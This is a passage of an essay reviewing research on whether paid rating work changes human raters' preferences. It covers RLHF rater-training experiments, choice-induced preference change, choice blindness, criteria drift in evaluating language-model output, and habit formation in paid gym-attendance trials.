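Paid raters spend much longer with a guideline than Ross's volunteers did. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) hired people in Minnesota to label online comments for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and moral outrage. Each rater worked about 170 hours over 10 weeks. During training, the raters discussed and helped improve the definitions, and then they met weekly to go over difficult examples. The researchers told them to consider what a comment's author felt and intended rather than impose their own feelings.

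Agreement was on average 0.248 higher across five qualities than on a comparable set of comments labeled by crowd workers in isolation. The two sets differed in other ways, so the discussions may not explain the whole difference. Still, together with Ross's result, this suggests that to learn a definition, raters need to practice using it and talk about it, not just read it.

The raters described that learning themselves. One said that hearing colleagues explain their reasoning "helped me refine my own approaches" to comments that were hard to label. The researchers noticed that raters were still finding new difficulties in the definitions weeks after they started. Some accounts also show that raters kept their personal opinions and had to work to follow a standard they had not fully adopted. One wrote, "Anything involving very far right politics was very difficult to remain unbiased."

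Here too, higher agreement doesn't prove that the raters adopted the standard, because they had a financial reason to agree. The researchers raised one group's pay from $15 to $18 an hour after it worked quickly and with good agreement.

When the job ended, the researchers gave the raters a 19-question survey and interviewed each of them. One survey question was whether their personal judgment and life experience had kept them from being objective, but none was about whether the work had changed their judgment, such as how they read comments in their own time. The only remark about lasting effects was about mental health rather than judgment. One rater doubted that the work had affected theirs in a "long-lasting way".

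A follow-up with these raters would have been valuable, because few people spend 170 hours discussing what counts as compassion. It would have needed a comparison group, since raters also revise their standards unprompted. The results would still have been hard to interpret, because these raters had helped write the definitions. A rater who still used the definition of moral outrage a year later might have been using one that was partly her own to begin with.

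### Training raters to fit the model

Some researchers want to change how raters choose. Training with a reward model, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on a rule that connects the model's scores to people's choices. The rule needs a score for each option but doesn't specify what raters are judging. In a task with several steps, they might judge what has happened so far or how good the decisions were. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make raters judge by whichever of these standards the engineers had assumed.

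The raters compared short clips of a van driving across a grid. Suppose the van starts five squares from its destination, each move subtracts 1 point, and arriving adds 50. In clip A, it drives three squares the wrong way and picks up a coin worth 1 point. In clip B, it drives three squares toward the destination.

Raters can compare the clips by *partial return*, the points earned so far. A has −2 points and B has −3, so A wins by 1, and the logistic rule predicts that raters will pick it 73% of the time. Raters can also use *regret*, the points that the van's moves have put out of reach. After clip B, the van can still finish with 45 points, the most it could have earned from the start. After clip A, it can finish with only 40, so B wins by 5, and the rule predicts that raters will pick it more than 99% of the time. If raters judge by regret and the engineers assume partial return, the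 reward model will learn the wrong scores.

In the first of three interventions, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people each clip's partial return or regret beside it, without telling them to use the number. About 40 people took part in each condition, and their choices shifted toward those favored by the measure they saw.

Next, they taught people the rule. Participants practiced calculating partial return or regret, rated practice clips, and received corrections and warnings about which reasons not to use. Each condition, including an untrained control group, had 10 people, and each person rated 50 pairs of clips. Again, people's choices moved toward the rule they had learned.

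The last intervention changed only the wording of the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points to partial return. Others read "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points to regret. With nine people per condition, the partial return wording had a small but statistically significant effect (p < 0.05), and the regret wording had no detectable effect.

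The researchers then tested whether training carried over to a different game by teaching people a rule in the van game and having them rate clips of a spaceship, with a different points system. People who had learned partial return applied it to the spaceship, but people who had learned regret came no closer to the regret rule than the control group. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to calculate in an unfamiliar game, and the people who had learned it did report more trouble focusing. The control group's choices also fitted regret fairly well without training, which left less room for training to have an effect.

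These results rest on few people. The significance tests in the training experiments compared hundreds of choices, but 50 choices by one person are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. The researchers also replaced anyone who failed their comprehension or attention checks. In the first training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The people who remained in the regret group may therefore have differed from those in the other two groups in more than their training.

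A bigger problem for judging whether people adopted the standard is that the trained raters and the control group answered different questions. The control group chose the path they preferred, while people trained in partial return chose the one with "the highest score so far". Someone can answer the second question correctly by doing arithmetic and may still prefer the other path. The spaceship result shows that people can apply a learned rule to new material, but not that they would use it if the choice were their own.

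### Whether only the expression changes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present their method as changing how people express their preferences but not what they value. The design of the van game nearly guarantees this, because the researchers told participants what coins, roadblocks and collisions with sheep were worth, and presumably nobody had strong feelings about any of them beforehand. The experiments therefore cannot show that the training would leave people's own values intact.

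A survey at the end of the first training experiment gives some support to the claim that people can obey a rule without adopting it. Participants rated how often they had agreed with the rule they were taught, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). Those who learned partial return followed the rule closely but gave an average rating of 4.2, which suggests they agreed with it only some of the time. Those who learned regret gave an average of 6.3, but untrained people tended to judge by regret anyway, so these participants may have agreed with the rule before they were taught it. The researchers didn't ask about agreement before the training, so they can't tell whether the training changed it.

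A better test would use things that people already care about, such as their own money and time. It could also use the researchers' observation that partial return and regret always favor the same trip when both trips start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance, because there is no future left to consider. If the vans in the example completed their trips, A would have at most 40 points and B could have 45, so both rules would favor B. Choices between finished trips therefore reveal what a person values whichever rule she uses, while choices between unfinished trips also depend on her rule.

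Researchers could have people choose between trips that pay real money and require real waiting. Some trips would already be finished, and participants would have to complete the others themselves. The researchers would then teach partial return to a randomly chosen half of the participants while the rest spent the same time on another task. Six months later, a different team would offer everyone the same kinds of choices and ask only which trip they preferred.

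If the trained group accepted longer waits for the same money in finished trips, and the others did not, the training would have changed what they valued, and the claim would be false. If their choices changed only for unfinished trips, they would have kept their values but adopted the rule, and would be losing money as a result. If neither choice had changed, but they could still work out which trip the rule favored, they would have learned the rule and followed it only as long as the job required.

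## People who compare, choose and grade

Picking one of two answers may make a rater like that answer more, even if no one has taught her a standard for judging them. Many raters compare pairs of answers all day. Psychologists have studied the effects of choosing for 70 years, though mostly with choices among household goods, snacks and vacations.

### Rate, choose, rate again

Their main method is the free-choice experiment, which the American psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. A participant rates a set of items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates the whole set again. Suppose Ana gives a toaster and a lamp 5 points out of 10 each, chooses the toaster, and then rates the toaster 6 and the lamp 4. Psychologists call this increase in the gap, here from 0 to 2 points, the *spreading of alternatives*.

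The usual explanation, as Lee and Holyoak (2023) point out, is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions conflict. Everything Ana liked about the lamp is now a reason to think she chose badly. She eases the discomfort by liking the lamp less and the toaster more. The main alternative, *self-perception*, is that people often don't know exactly how much they like something and work it out from their own behavior, as an observer would. Ana notices that she took the toaster and concludes that she must like it better.

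Both explanations give some reason to expect a weaker effect in raters. A rater who rejects an answer gives up nothing she wanted, so she has little discomfort to ease. And if she picked the other answer because a company paid her to apply its rules, she can infer little about her own taste from that choice.

A newer account, which fits raters better, is that deciding between two closely matched options makes people look harder at both, and they may notice things they had overlooked. Some brain-imaging results suggest that preferences shift during the decision, before there is any choice to justify. If so, careful comparison alone could change a rater's preferences, whether or not she cares about the outcome.

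### How noisy ratings can imitate a change

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued that the free-choice experiment would show spreading (a wider gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected items after the choice) even if choosing didn't change what people liked. They reasoned that the first ratings are imprecise, and that the choice reveals which item the person already liked better.

Suppose each of Ana's ratings is one point above or below her true liking, with equal chance. She has rated both items 5, so her true liking for each is either 4 or 6. If those values are equally common, the four possible combinations are equally likely. She picks the item she truly prefers, or either one if she likes them equally.

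| True liking for the toaster | True liking for the lamp | True liking for the item she picks | True liking for the item she rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Average** | | **5.5** | **4.5** |

Her second ratings are also off by a point, but those errors average out. Over many such pairs, the chosen item appears to rise from 5 to 5.5 and the rejected one to fall from 5 to 4.5. This creates a 1-point spread even though Ana's preferences never changed.

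The critique was serious because decades of experiments had not controlled for this artifact. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) reports that Chen and Risen found little or no evidence of a real change once they removed it.

The same mistake is easy to make about raters. A company might find that its raters score plain answers higher after a month of choosing them over flowery ones. If the company selected those answers because the raters had chosen them, some of the rise would appear even if the raters had not changed.

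### Designs that get around the objection

One solution is to add a control group that rates everything twice and chooses only afterward. In the example, this group also shows a spread of 1 point, because Ana tends to choose the item she already prefers. If people who choose between the two ratings show a spread of 1.6 points, the extra 0.6 is the effect of choosing.

Of the first studies with this control, some found no effect, some found only that ratings of rejected items fell, and others found only that ratings of chosen items rose. *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change* (2010), a brain-imaging study with a suitable control, found that choosing changed both people's ratings and activity in the striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward.

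In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) had people choose between vacation destinations they could not see, so their choices could not reflect earlier preferences. People still came to rate the destinations higher after learning that they had picked them.

Enisman and colleagues then combined 43 studies that had avoided the artifact, with 2,191 participants. They found a modest average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), which is hard to explain by chance. An effect of that size would move a typical person from the middle of a group to about the 66th percentile. They found no sign that journals had inflated the effect by publishing mainly successful studies.

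Choosing may not always change preferences. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) describes a large, preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk, with real incentives, in which merely choosing had no detectable effect. This may be because a gamble consists of a few stated numbers, which leaves little to reinterpret after the choice, whereas a vacation in Greece has many features that a person can decide to care about more. Chatbot replies seem closer to vacations in this respect. The real incentives could also explain the difference, and most paid raters have no personal stake in which answer wins.

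Economists routinely estimate people's preferences from their past choices and use them to predict future choices. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* argues that this makes sense only if people's choices follow a stable pattern. Reward models depend on the same assumption.

### Vacation choices three years on

Most free-choice experiments end within an hour, but *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* (Sharot, Fleming and colleagues, 2012) followed participants for years. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Preferences Change to Reflect the Choices We Make*, 39 undergraduates rated how happy they would be to vacation at each of 80 destinations. They then made hypothetical choices between destinations and rated the destinations again, both immediately and 2.5 to 3 years later. The choices had altered their ratings both times, but only when the students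 had made the choices themselves.

A long delay does not remove Chen and Risen's artifact. If Ana truly preferred the toaster at the start, she may well still prefer it three years later, so noise could produce a gap that looks lasting. The researchers did check that preferences from before the choice could not explain their result.

This is the longest-lasting change from a single choice in the evidence so far, and it meets the definition of a durable change. It is also surprising, because few people would remember three years later which of two imaginary vacations they had picked in an experiment. The study started with only 39 students, so it needs to be repeated with more people before anyone relies on the finding. The students also rated the same 80 destinations each time, so they could show a lasting preference for Greece over Thailand even if their general preference between beaches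 and cities hadn't changed.

### Choices people never made

In *choice blindness* experiments, researchers deceive people about what they chose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials they secretly swapped the photographs, handed people the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and they often gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made.

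*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites two later experiments in which people came to prefer the swapped option. In one, false feedback about faces influenced participants' later choices. In the other, researchers secretly reversed participants' answers to political questions, and the participants' voting intentions shifted.

Chen and Risen's artifact does not easily explain these results, because it favors the item a person actually chose, and here people moved toward the one they had rejected. Some switching is still due to noise, so researchers have to compare swapped trials with ordinary ones. If people repeat 80% of their ordinary choices but only 60% of the swapped ones, the false feedback accounts for 20 percentage points of switching, and the other 20 would have happened anyway.

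The findings also favor self-perception, and *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2012) discusses this connection. Someone who believes she chose a face has evidence that she likes it, even if she didn't choose it. Dissonance could still contribute, since she may feel uneasy about a choice she only thinks she made.

Wu applied the method to ratings of AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After four of each person's comparisons, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%.

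One participant had picked a reply explaining that people once associated the planet Venus, a bright "star" in the morning sky, with the Devil. The other reply said that Lucifer is a planet. When the page showed her this second reply as if she had chosen it, she praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

She was not typical, since only 42 of the 200 justifications drew on the swapped reply. Another 69 drew on the reply the person had really chosen, and 71 were too vague to match to either. Eleven people objected at least once, and nine more said nothing at the time but described the swap in a questionnaire afterward. Many participants evidently kept their original reasons, and some may have stayed silent because they didn't care or didn't want to make trouble.

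Wu argues that choice blindness changes preferences as well as hiding them, but the evidence for this comes from the studies of faces and politics. The rating experiment did not ask people to compare the same replies again. It would be easy to repeat it with that question added, and trials like the 42 on which people took in the swapped reply would be the most informative. Ordinary raters also seldom see a false record of their own choices. For them, the experiment mainly suggests that people hold some judgments about unfamiliar text loosely, which might make those judgments easy to change.

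### Criteria that change during grading

A shopper can pick a toaster without saying what makes a good one, but people who grade AI output often have to state their criteria. Those criteria also change.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps software developers write automatic tests for a language model's output. One model suggests criteria, such as a limit on length, and another writes several candidate tests for each. Meanwhile, the developer gives a sample of outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen keeps the tests that pass the outputs she liked and fail the ones she disliked.

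Shankar and colleagues had nine practitioners use the tool and found that they did not fully know what they wanted when they started, although the method works best when developers do. Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining them as they saw more, and participants went back to change earlier grades. The researchers called this *criteria drift* and concluded that nobody can settle all the criteria before looking at the outputs, because some depend on the particular outputs a person sees.

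Nine people using one tool is a small basis for a general claim, but others have since built on the finding. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool that helps users derive their rules from examples, because people tend to discover their criteria while working with outputs.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for the drift more systematically. They asked experts and laypeople in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria twice, first after reading only the request to the AI and again after seeing its answer. Five language models did the same. The researchers again found drift. In the second stage, all three kinds of evaluator wrote criteria about features in the answer. Experts also added criteria in response to errors, and laypeople in response to gaps, but the models did neither.

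The language models' criteria also came to reflect what was in the answer they read, even though reading an answer does not change a model's parameters. Criteria can therefore change simply because there is new material to comment on, without any lasting change in whoever writes them. This may also explain some of the drift in people's criteria.

Drift does not always lead to better criteria. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated AI answers over three rounds using a detailed set of criteria. Their evaluations drifted between rounds, and they merged separate criteria into a few broad impressions, which is quicker than applying each one. They also tended to reward long answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

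### Judging the same item twice

Researchers can separate drift from noise by giving raters items they have already judged, without telling them. Suppose a rater marks 80 answers as good or bad, sees them again weeks later, and changes 20 verdicts. If 10 went from good to bad and 10 from bad to good, she is inconsistent but no stricter than before. If 17 went from good to bad and only 3 the other way, she has probably become stricter. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 times in 1,000.

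Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used such repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, which studies the phrase "rather than". The phrase has become far more common in research papers since researchers began using language models to help write them. Two of the researchers each labeled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing which papers they came from. They worked in two batches on different days. Each batch contained 40 hidden repeats of items from early in that batch, or 80 per person.

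| Result on the 80 repeats | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Same label both times | 61 | 67 |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" to another label | 4 | 0 |
| Other changes | 12 | 11 |

The first annotator kept 76% of the labels and the second kept 84%. Neither shows a clear trend toward annoyance, although the first had the impression that the phrase was growing more annoying with every encounter. In the main set of 1,000, the annotator's rate of "annoying" labels stayed roughly flat after the first fifth of the work. People's reports that a job has changed their taste therefore need to be checked against what they choose.

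But the repeats could have missed a real change. The first annotator made only seven changes to or from "annoying", and all seven would have had to go the same way to be significant by the usual standard. The second made only two, too few to be significant in any pattern. The repeats also came within a batch, so they could not detect a shift between days, though other results hint at one. The second annotator found 5.6% of uses in recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The first annotator found none of the uses in papers from 2019 annoying in the first batch, but 4 of 100 in the second.

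This study is unusually relevant to whether rating changes taste because annoyance is a personal reaction. But both annotators were authors who expected recent uses to annoy them more, and no comparison group read the same sentences without labeling them.

Zamaraeva and colleagues also mention a mechanism that could shift a rater's standard without her noticing. Levari and colleagues found in 2018 that when examples of a category become rare, people start to include cases they would once have left out, and that warnings and incentives did not prevent this. Suppose a rater scores flattery from 0 to 10 in her head and marks down anything above 6. As her feedback makes the chatbot less flattering, replies above 6 almost disappear, and she begins to mark down the 5s.

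Longer gaps between repeated ratings leave more time for other influences. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 scientists rate seven research ideas in each of two sessions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, which came from a published paper, appeared in both. Its average score rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the scientists as a group may not have changed.

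Individual scientists were much less consistent. The researchers calculated that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before they could be confident the change wasn't random. Each person scored only one idea twice, so the researchers could not tell whether a scientist had changed her mind or answered carelessly. The title's claim that judgment "drifts" therefore goes beyond the evidence, which establishes only that repeated judgments vary a lot.

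They also estimated how much each of eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, counted toward a scientist's overall score, and found no significant change in these weights. If that result is right, the scientists may have become slightly more generous without changing what they value. When a rater becomes equally more generous toward two answers, their order stays the same, so a company that sees its raters' scores go up should check whether they rank the answers differently before concluding that their preferences have changed.

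Raters can also get worse at a task. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined records of people labeling small pictures of objects such as cats and trucks. The accuracy of nine annotators who had passed the attention checks fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. Because the pictures have correct labels, this drop can be recognized as error rather than a change in taste. When people rate prose, there is often no correct label, so a tired rater can look like one whose taste has changed. Retesting the rater after a rest would help to tell the two apart.

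### Better understanding or a new preference

Suppose Ana starts a grading job with the criterion that a good reply is short. She then adds a criterion about safety limits because a short reply about a painkiller didn't give the maximum dose. She would have marked that reply down even if she had seen it before she started. Her goals are the same, but she has learned that a short reply can leave out safety information.

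After judging 300 replies, a rater may find that she can no longer stand bulleted lists. If she has learned nothing new about them and would have been happy with the same lists on her first day, her preference has changed.

The practical difference is whether Ana on the first day, given the same information, would have agreed with Ana today. Criteria drift mostly looks like the painkiller case. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts often wrote their fact-based criteria after reading the request but before seeing any answer. They already knew what tends to go wrong, so they had less to discover.

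The changed grades in Shankar and colleagues' study could reflect either discovery or a change in taste. People seemed to be correcting what they saw as mistakes, but someone whose taste has changed may also see her old grades as mistakes. Her opinion of them can't show which happened, because she is judging them by her current taste.

Sometimes there is no earlier opinion to compare. Wu draws on a long line of psychological research according to which people form many preferences when asked for them, instead of recalling them. If Ana had never thought about bulleted lists, the job gave her a new preference. It may last as long as any other, but it would be odd to say that the job had overwritten what she wanted.

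Varying the order of the material would be a good test. Researchers could have two groups grade the same 200 replies, 100 curt and 100 gushing, with one group starting with the curt replies and the other with the gushing ones. Both groups would finish with the same information, so if grading only helps people discover what they wanted all along, their final criteria should be much the same on average. If the group that started with the curt replies ends up with a different view of warmth, the order has shaped their preferences. The researchers should wait a week or so before asking about their criteria, so that the groups don't just react to whatever they saw last.

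### From one choice to hundreds

A paid rater's work differs from a free-choice experiment in several ways, and they don't all point in the same direction.

A rater's choices are less personal than those of the students who chose vacations, who were imagining their own happiness. The students' ratings changed only when they had made the choice themselves. A rater who applies a company's guideline may feel that the company made the choice, while one who is simply asked "Which reply is better?" has more reason to see the choice as her own.

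Many of her choices are close, however, and psychologists look for the effect in close choices. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels for the same pairs 56% of the time, barely more often than by chance. Many of those pairs must have been nearly equal in quality, or the participants had little to go on. Raters also often have to explain their choices, which gives them practice in finding fault with the answer they rejected.

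The biggest difference is that Ana rarely sees the same answer twice, whereas she might use a toaster she chose for years. Choosing a reply about Venus may make her like that reply more, but it will change her taste only if the effect spreads to a feature other replies share, such as plainness. The experiments on choosing did not test for that, because they had people rate the same items before and after.

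Researchers could adapt the free-choice design to test whether comparing replies changes people's general taste. Everyone would first rate a set of replies by how much they would like to receive them. One group would then compare 300 pairs in which one reply is plainer than the other, while a control group would read the same pairs but compare them only after a second round of ratings. That round would include new plain and flowery replies. If people who had mostly picked plain replies now liked the new plain ones more than similar people in the control group did, comparing would have changed their general taste.

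Each choice may have only a weak effect, but repeated choices might add up. Grzywacz (2025), in *A Computational Analysis of the Effect of Hard Choices*, simulated people who repeatedly choose between two equally good actions. In the standard version, the simulated person receives no rewards and adjusts only to stay consistent with recent choices. The choices are random at first, but a small imbalance appears by chance, the person adapts to it, and the imbalance grows. With a memory of 20 choices, the person eventually chose only one of the actions in all 40 simulations, after 160 rounds on average. Doubling the memory to 40 choices raised the average to 450 rounds. Identical simulated people ended up with opposite preferences because their first few choices happened to differ.

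These are simulations, and real people have tastes and information that counteract the drift. But a rater can easily make 450 close comparisons in a few weeks, so the model predicts that raters who work alone and without a guideline will agree less with one another on close pairs as the months go by. Companies could check their records for this. In Grzywacz's model, rewards can influence which action wins, so raters who earn more by agreeing with their colleagues might drift together instead. In that case, high agreement among experienced raters would not be evidence that their preferences had stayed the same.

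## People paid to go to the gym

Grzywacz's simulated people came to prefer whatever they had repeatedly chosen. The best-measured evidence on whether repetition has a lasting effect on real people comes from gyms. Several teams of economists have paid people to exercise for about a month, stopped paying, and counted their gym visits for weeks or months afterward. Members swipe a card or log in to enter, so the counts don't depend on memory. Paid gymgoers also resemble paid raters in one important way, since someone else pays them to repeat an activity and later stops paying.

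### How an action becomes automatic

Psychologists usually describe a habit as forming when a person repeats an action in the same setting. At first, Ana has to decide to drink a glass of water with lunch. After enough lunches, sitting down to eat becomes a *cue*, and she pours the water without deciding to. Psychologists call this *automaticity*, meaning that the action takes little effort or attention, starts without a deliberate intention and is hard to stop.

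To watch automaticity grow, Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, to choose something healthy to do every day for 12 weeks. Each volunteer tied the action to a daily event, such as eating fruit with lunch or running before dinner. On the study website, they rated statements such as "I do without thinking", which gave an automaticity score from 0 to 42. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

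y = a − b × e^(−cx)

Here y is the score on day x, a is the plateau it approaches, b is the distance from the starting score to the plateau, and c is how quickly the score approaches the plateau. The median values were a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042. Someone with these values would start at 5 and gain 1.2 points on the first day, but only 0.1 on the sixtieth. She would get within 5% of her plateau after about 68 days.

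Lally and colleagues calculated a median time of 66 days from the individual curves, with a range of 18 to 254. These figures cover only the 39 volunteers whose scores fitted the curve well, out of 82 who supplied enough data. Many of the others had performed their action less consistently. The study lasted 84 days, but at least a quarter of the 39 had estimated times of more than 100 days, so the longest times are extrapolations. Missing a single day lowered the score by only 0.29 points on average, and the score recovered once the person resumed.

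The volunteers had chosen their own habits and wanted to form them, whereas a company assigns a rater her task. *Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), a review of 20 studies with 2,601 participants, reports that people form stronger habits when they choose the behavior themselves. Only four of the studies measured how long a habit took to form. Two reported medians of 59 and 66 days, and another reported means of 106 days for stretching in the morning and 154 for stretching in the evening. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the researchers' threshold for a habit.

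Singh and colleagues also pooled 12 studies and found that habit scores rose by 0.69 standard deviations between the start and the end of a program. That probably overstates the programs' effect, because a before-and-after comparison includes any change that would have happened anyway. An earlier review of exercise programs, which they cite, compared participants with control groups and found a difference of 0.31. They rated 11 of their 20 studies as having a high risk of bias.

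### Six months for the gym, weeks for washing hands

For *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation?* (2023), Anastasia Buyalskaya and her colleagues analyzed more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and more than 40 million of handwashing in hospitals, instead of using questionnaires. They built a statistical model for each person that predicted the behavior from its context, such as the day of the week or the time since the last visit. They treated a habit as formed once the person's behavior was about as predictable as it would get.

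Caltech's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits* reports that, by this measure, people took an average of about six months to form a gym habit and a few weeks to form a handwashing habit. Some of the hospital workers may already have had the handwashing habit, but the researchers assumed that workers had to rebuild it when the hospital introduced badges that recorded their handwashing. Predictability is also an imperfect sign of habit. A woman who goes to the gym every Monday for her favorite class is predictable, but she may decide each time whether to go.

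The gap between the two behaviors is still large, and complexity may explain part of it. People in *Habits, Quick and Easy* rated exercise the most complex of 25 behaviors and handwashing one of the simplest. Frequency matters too. If the 40 million observations were spread evenly over the 3,000 or so hospital workers and their nearly 100 shifts, each worker had about 130 occasions to wash per shift, or a couple of thousand in a few weeks. Lally's volunteers seemed to need far fewer repetitions, but they spread theirs over two months. The two studies measured habit differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a thousand repetitions may be less effective in one week than over a year.

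By both estimates, the number of paid gym visits looks small. Someone who exercises twice a week for six months makes about 52 visits, while the trials typically paid for eight or nine. If each visit counted for as much as one day in Lally's study, eight visits would raise the score of a person with the median curve from 5 to about 14. Lally and colleagues did not count a behavior as a habit if its score leveled off below 21.

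### Eight visits in a month

Even so, eight visits had a surprisingly large effect in the first two trials. Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, began by randomly dividing 120 University of Chicago students into three equal groups. Everyone received a leaflet about the benefits of exercise. The first group had nothing more to do. The second earned $25 for going to the gym once in the following week. The third also earned $25 for that visit, plus $100 for going eight more times over the next four weeks.

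The second trial, in San Diego, tested whether the extra money or the visits explained the first trial's result. All participants received $175 for attending three meetings and having their weight, pulse and other measurements taken. Some also had to visit the gym once during the next month, and others eight times. Charness and Gneezy analyzed 156 of the 168 students they recruited, leaving out those who missed meetings.

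| Group | Visits per week before | Visits per week after |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, no visits required | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Chicago, one visit | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Chicago, one visit plus eight more | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| San Diego, no visits required | 0.81 | 1.10 |
| San Diego, one visit | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| San Diego, eight visits | 0.52 | 1.46 |

The "after" figures cover the seven weeks following the program in Chicago and 13 weeks in San Diego. Compared with the group that had no required visits, the eight-visit group gained 0.67 visits a week in Chicago and 0.65 in San Diego. A single required visit did little, so introducing students to the gym was not enough. Attendance did not decline significantly in either trial during the follow-up, which ended with the school year. The San Diego students also seem to have exercised rather than just swiped their cards, since the eight-visit group lost an average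 of 0.3 kilograms over 20 weeks while the group with no required visits gained 0.6.

The whole gain came from people who had been going less than once a week. In San Diego, their attendance rose from 0.20 to 1.41 visits a week. The 11 students in the eight-visit group who had already been going regularly went slightly less often afterward, falling from 1.90 visits a week to 1.71. With so few people, this could easily be chance, but it would also be expected if payment had made exercise feel like a job, an effect economists call *crowding out*.

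The same split could occur among raters. AI companies hire many professional writers, who have judged prose for years and are like people who already went to the gym regularly. If the pattern holds, rating will affect them less than it affects people who had rarely compared two versions of a paragraph. A study that recruited only writers could then find no effect even if other raters had changed a great deal.

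### After the winter break

Acland and Levy (2014), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, repeated the experiment at Berkeley and followed people for longer. They recruited 120 students and staff who said they did not exercise regularly at a gym, and analyzed data from 111 of them. Everyone could earn $25 for one visit in the first week. A randomly chosen half could then earn $100 by going twice a week for four weeks, and about 80% of them did.

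| Period | Extra visits per week by the $100 group |
|---|---|
| Four weeks of payment | 1.45 |
| Eight weeks after payment | 0.19 |
| Following semester, after a four-week winter break | 0.10 |

Only about 13% of the increase, or 0.19 visits, remained after payment ended, and perhaps 7% remained after the break. (The 7% uses the regression table's figure of 0.10 visits, but the text gives 0.05.) Acland and Levy conclude that the habit had largely decayed. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval for the 0.10 estimate runs from about −0.05 to 0.24. The effect may have disappeared or stayed at 0.19.

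The effect soon after payment was less than a third of the 0.64 visits that Acland and Levy calculated from the Chicago data with the same method. Their comparison group had earned money for a visit, but this can't explain the difference, because the Chicago group they used for comparison had too. The difference might be due to chance, since a test of whether the two effects differed gave p = 0.06.

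The average also conceals a split in the $100 group, where most people either changed little or went about 1 to 1.5 more times a week. Acland and Levy found almost nothing that predicted who would change, apart from agreeing that "fitness is important". If rating work is similar, a small average shift among former raters could mean that most haven't changed and a few have changed considerably. Researchers should therefore report the spread of individual changes.

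Participants predicted their own behavior poorly. Before the month of payment, they predicted that they would later go to the gym between 2.5 and 5.5 times as often as they actually did. The $100 group also seems not to have foreseen that the program would increase their attendance. Asking raters whether they expect the job to change them would probably be no more informative.

### Larger trials

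The campus trials had at most 66 people in a group, but in *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012) studied 1,000 employees of a Fortune 500 company. For four weeks, a randomly chosen group could earn $10 for each visit to the company gym, up to three visits a week. Attendance doubled. In the first month after the payments stopped, people kept only a quarter of the increase, and by the second month most of it had gone. Employees who had not belonged to the gym before kept somewhat more.

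When the payments ended, the researchers offered half of the incentive group a *commitment contract*. An employee could put up her own money and promise to keep using the gym for two more months. If she broke the promise, the money went to charity. The group offered the contract kept half of its increase in gym use during those two months and was still exercising more than the control group a year after the payments had ended.

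Only 12% of the employees who received the offer signed a contract, so a small minority may account for most of the lasting effect. The contract also extended signers' financial incentive to exercise from one month to three, which is closer to the time habits seem to take to form. But signing could have helped in other ways, such as by making people think of themselves as gymgoers. Raters are often paid for longer than a month. For example, the Minnesota raters who labeled comments for Schmer-Galunder and colleagues worked for ten weeks.

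Payment does not always increase attendance. Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes a trial with 836 new gym members. Some were offered a $30 or $60 gift card for going nine times in six weeks, and a control group received $30 regardless. The average member went twice in the first week and once a week after eight weeks. The payments made no significant difference, and Case Western Reserve University reported that they had no lasting effect either. These new members already meant to go, so $30 may have added little to their motivation.

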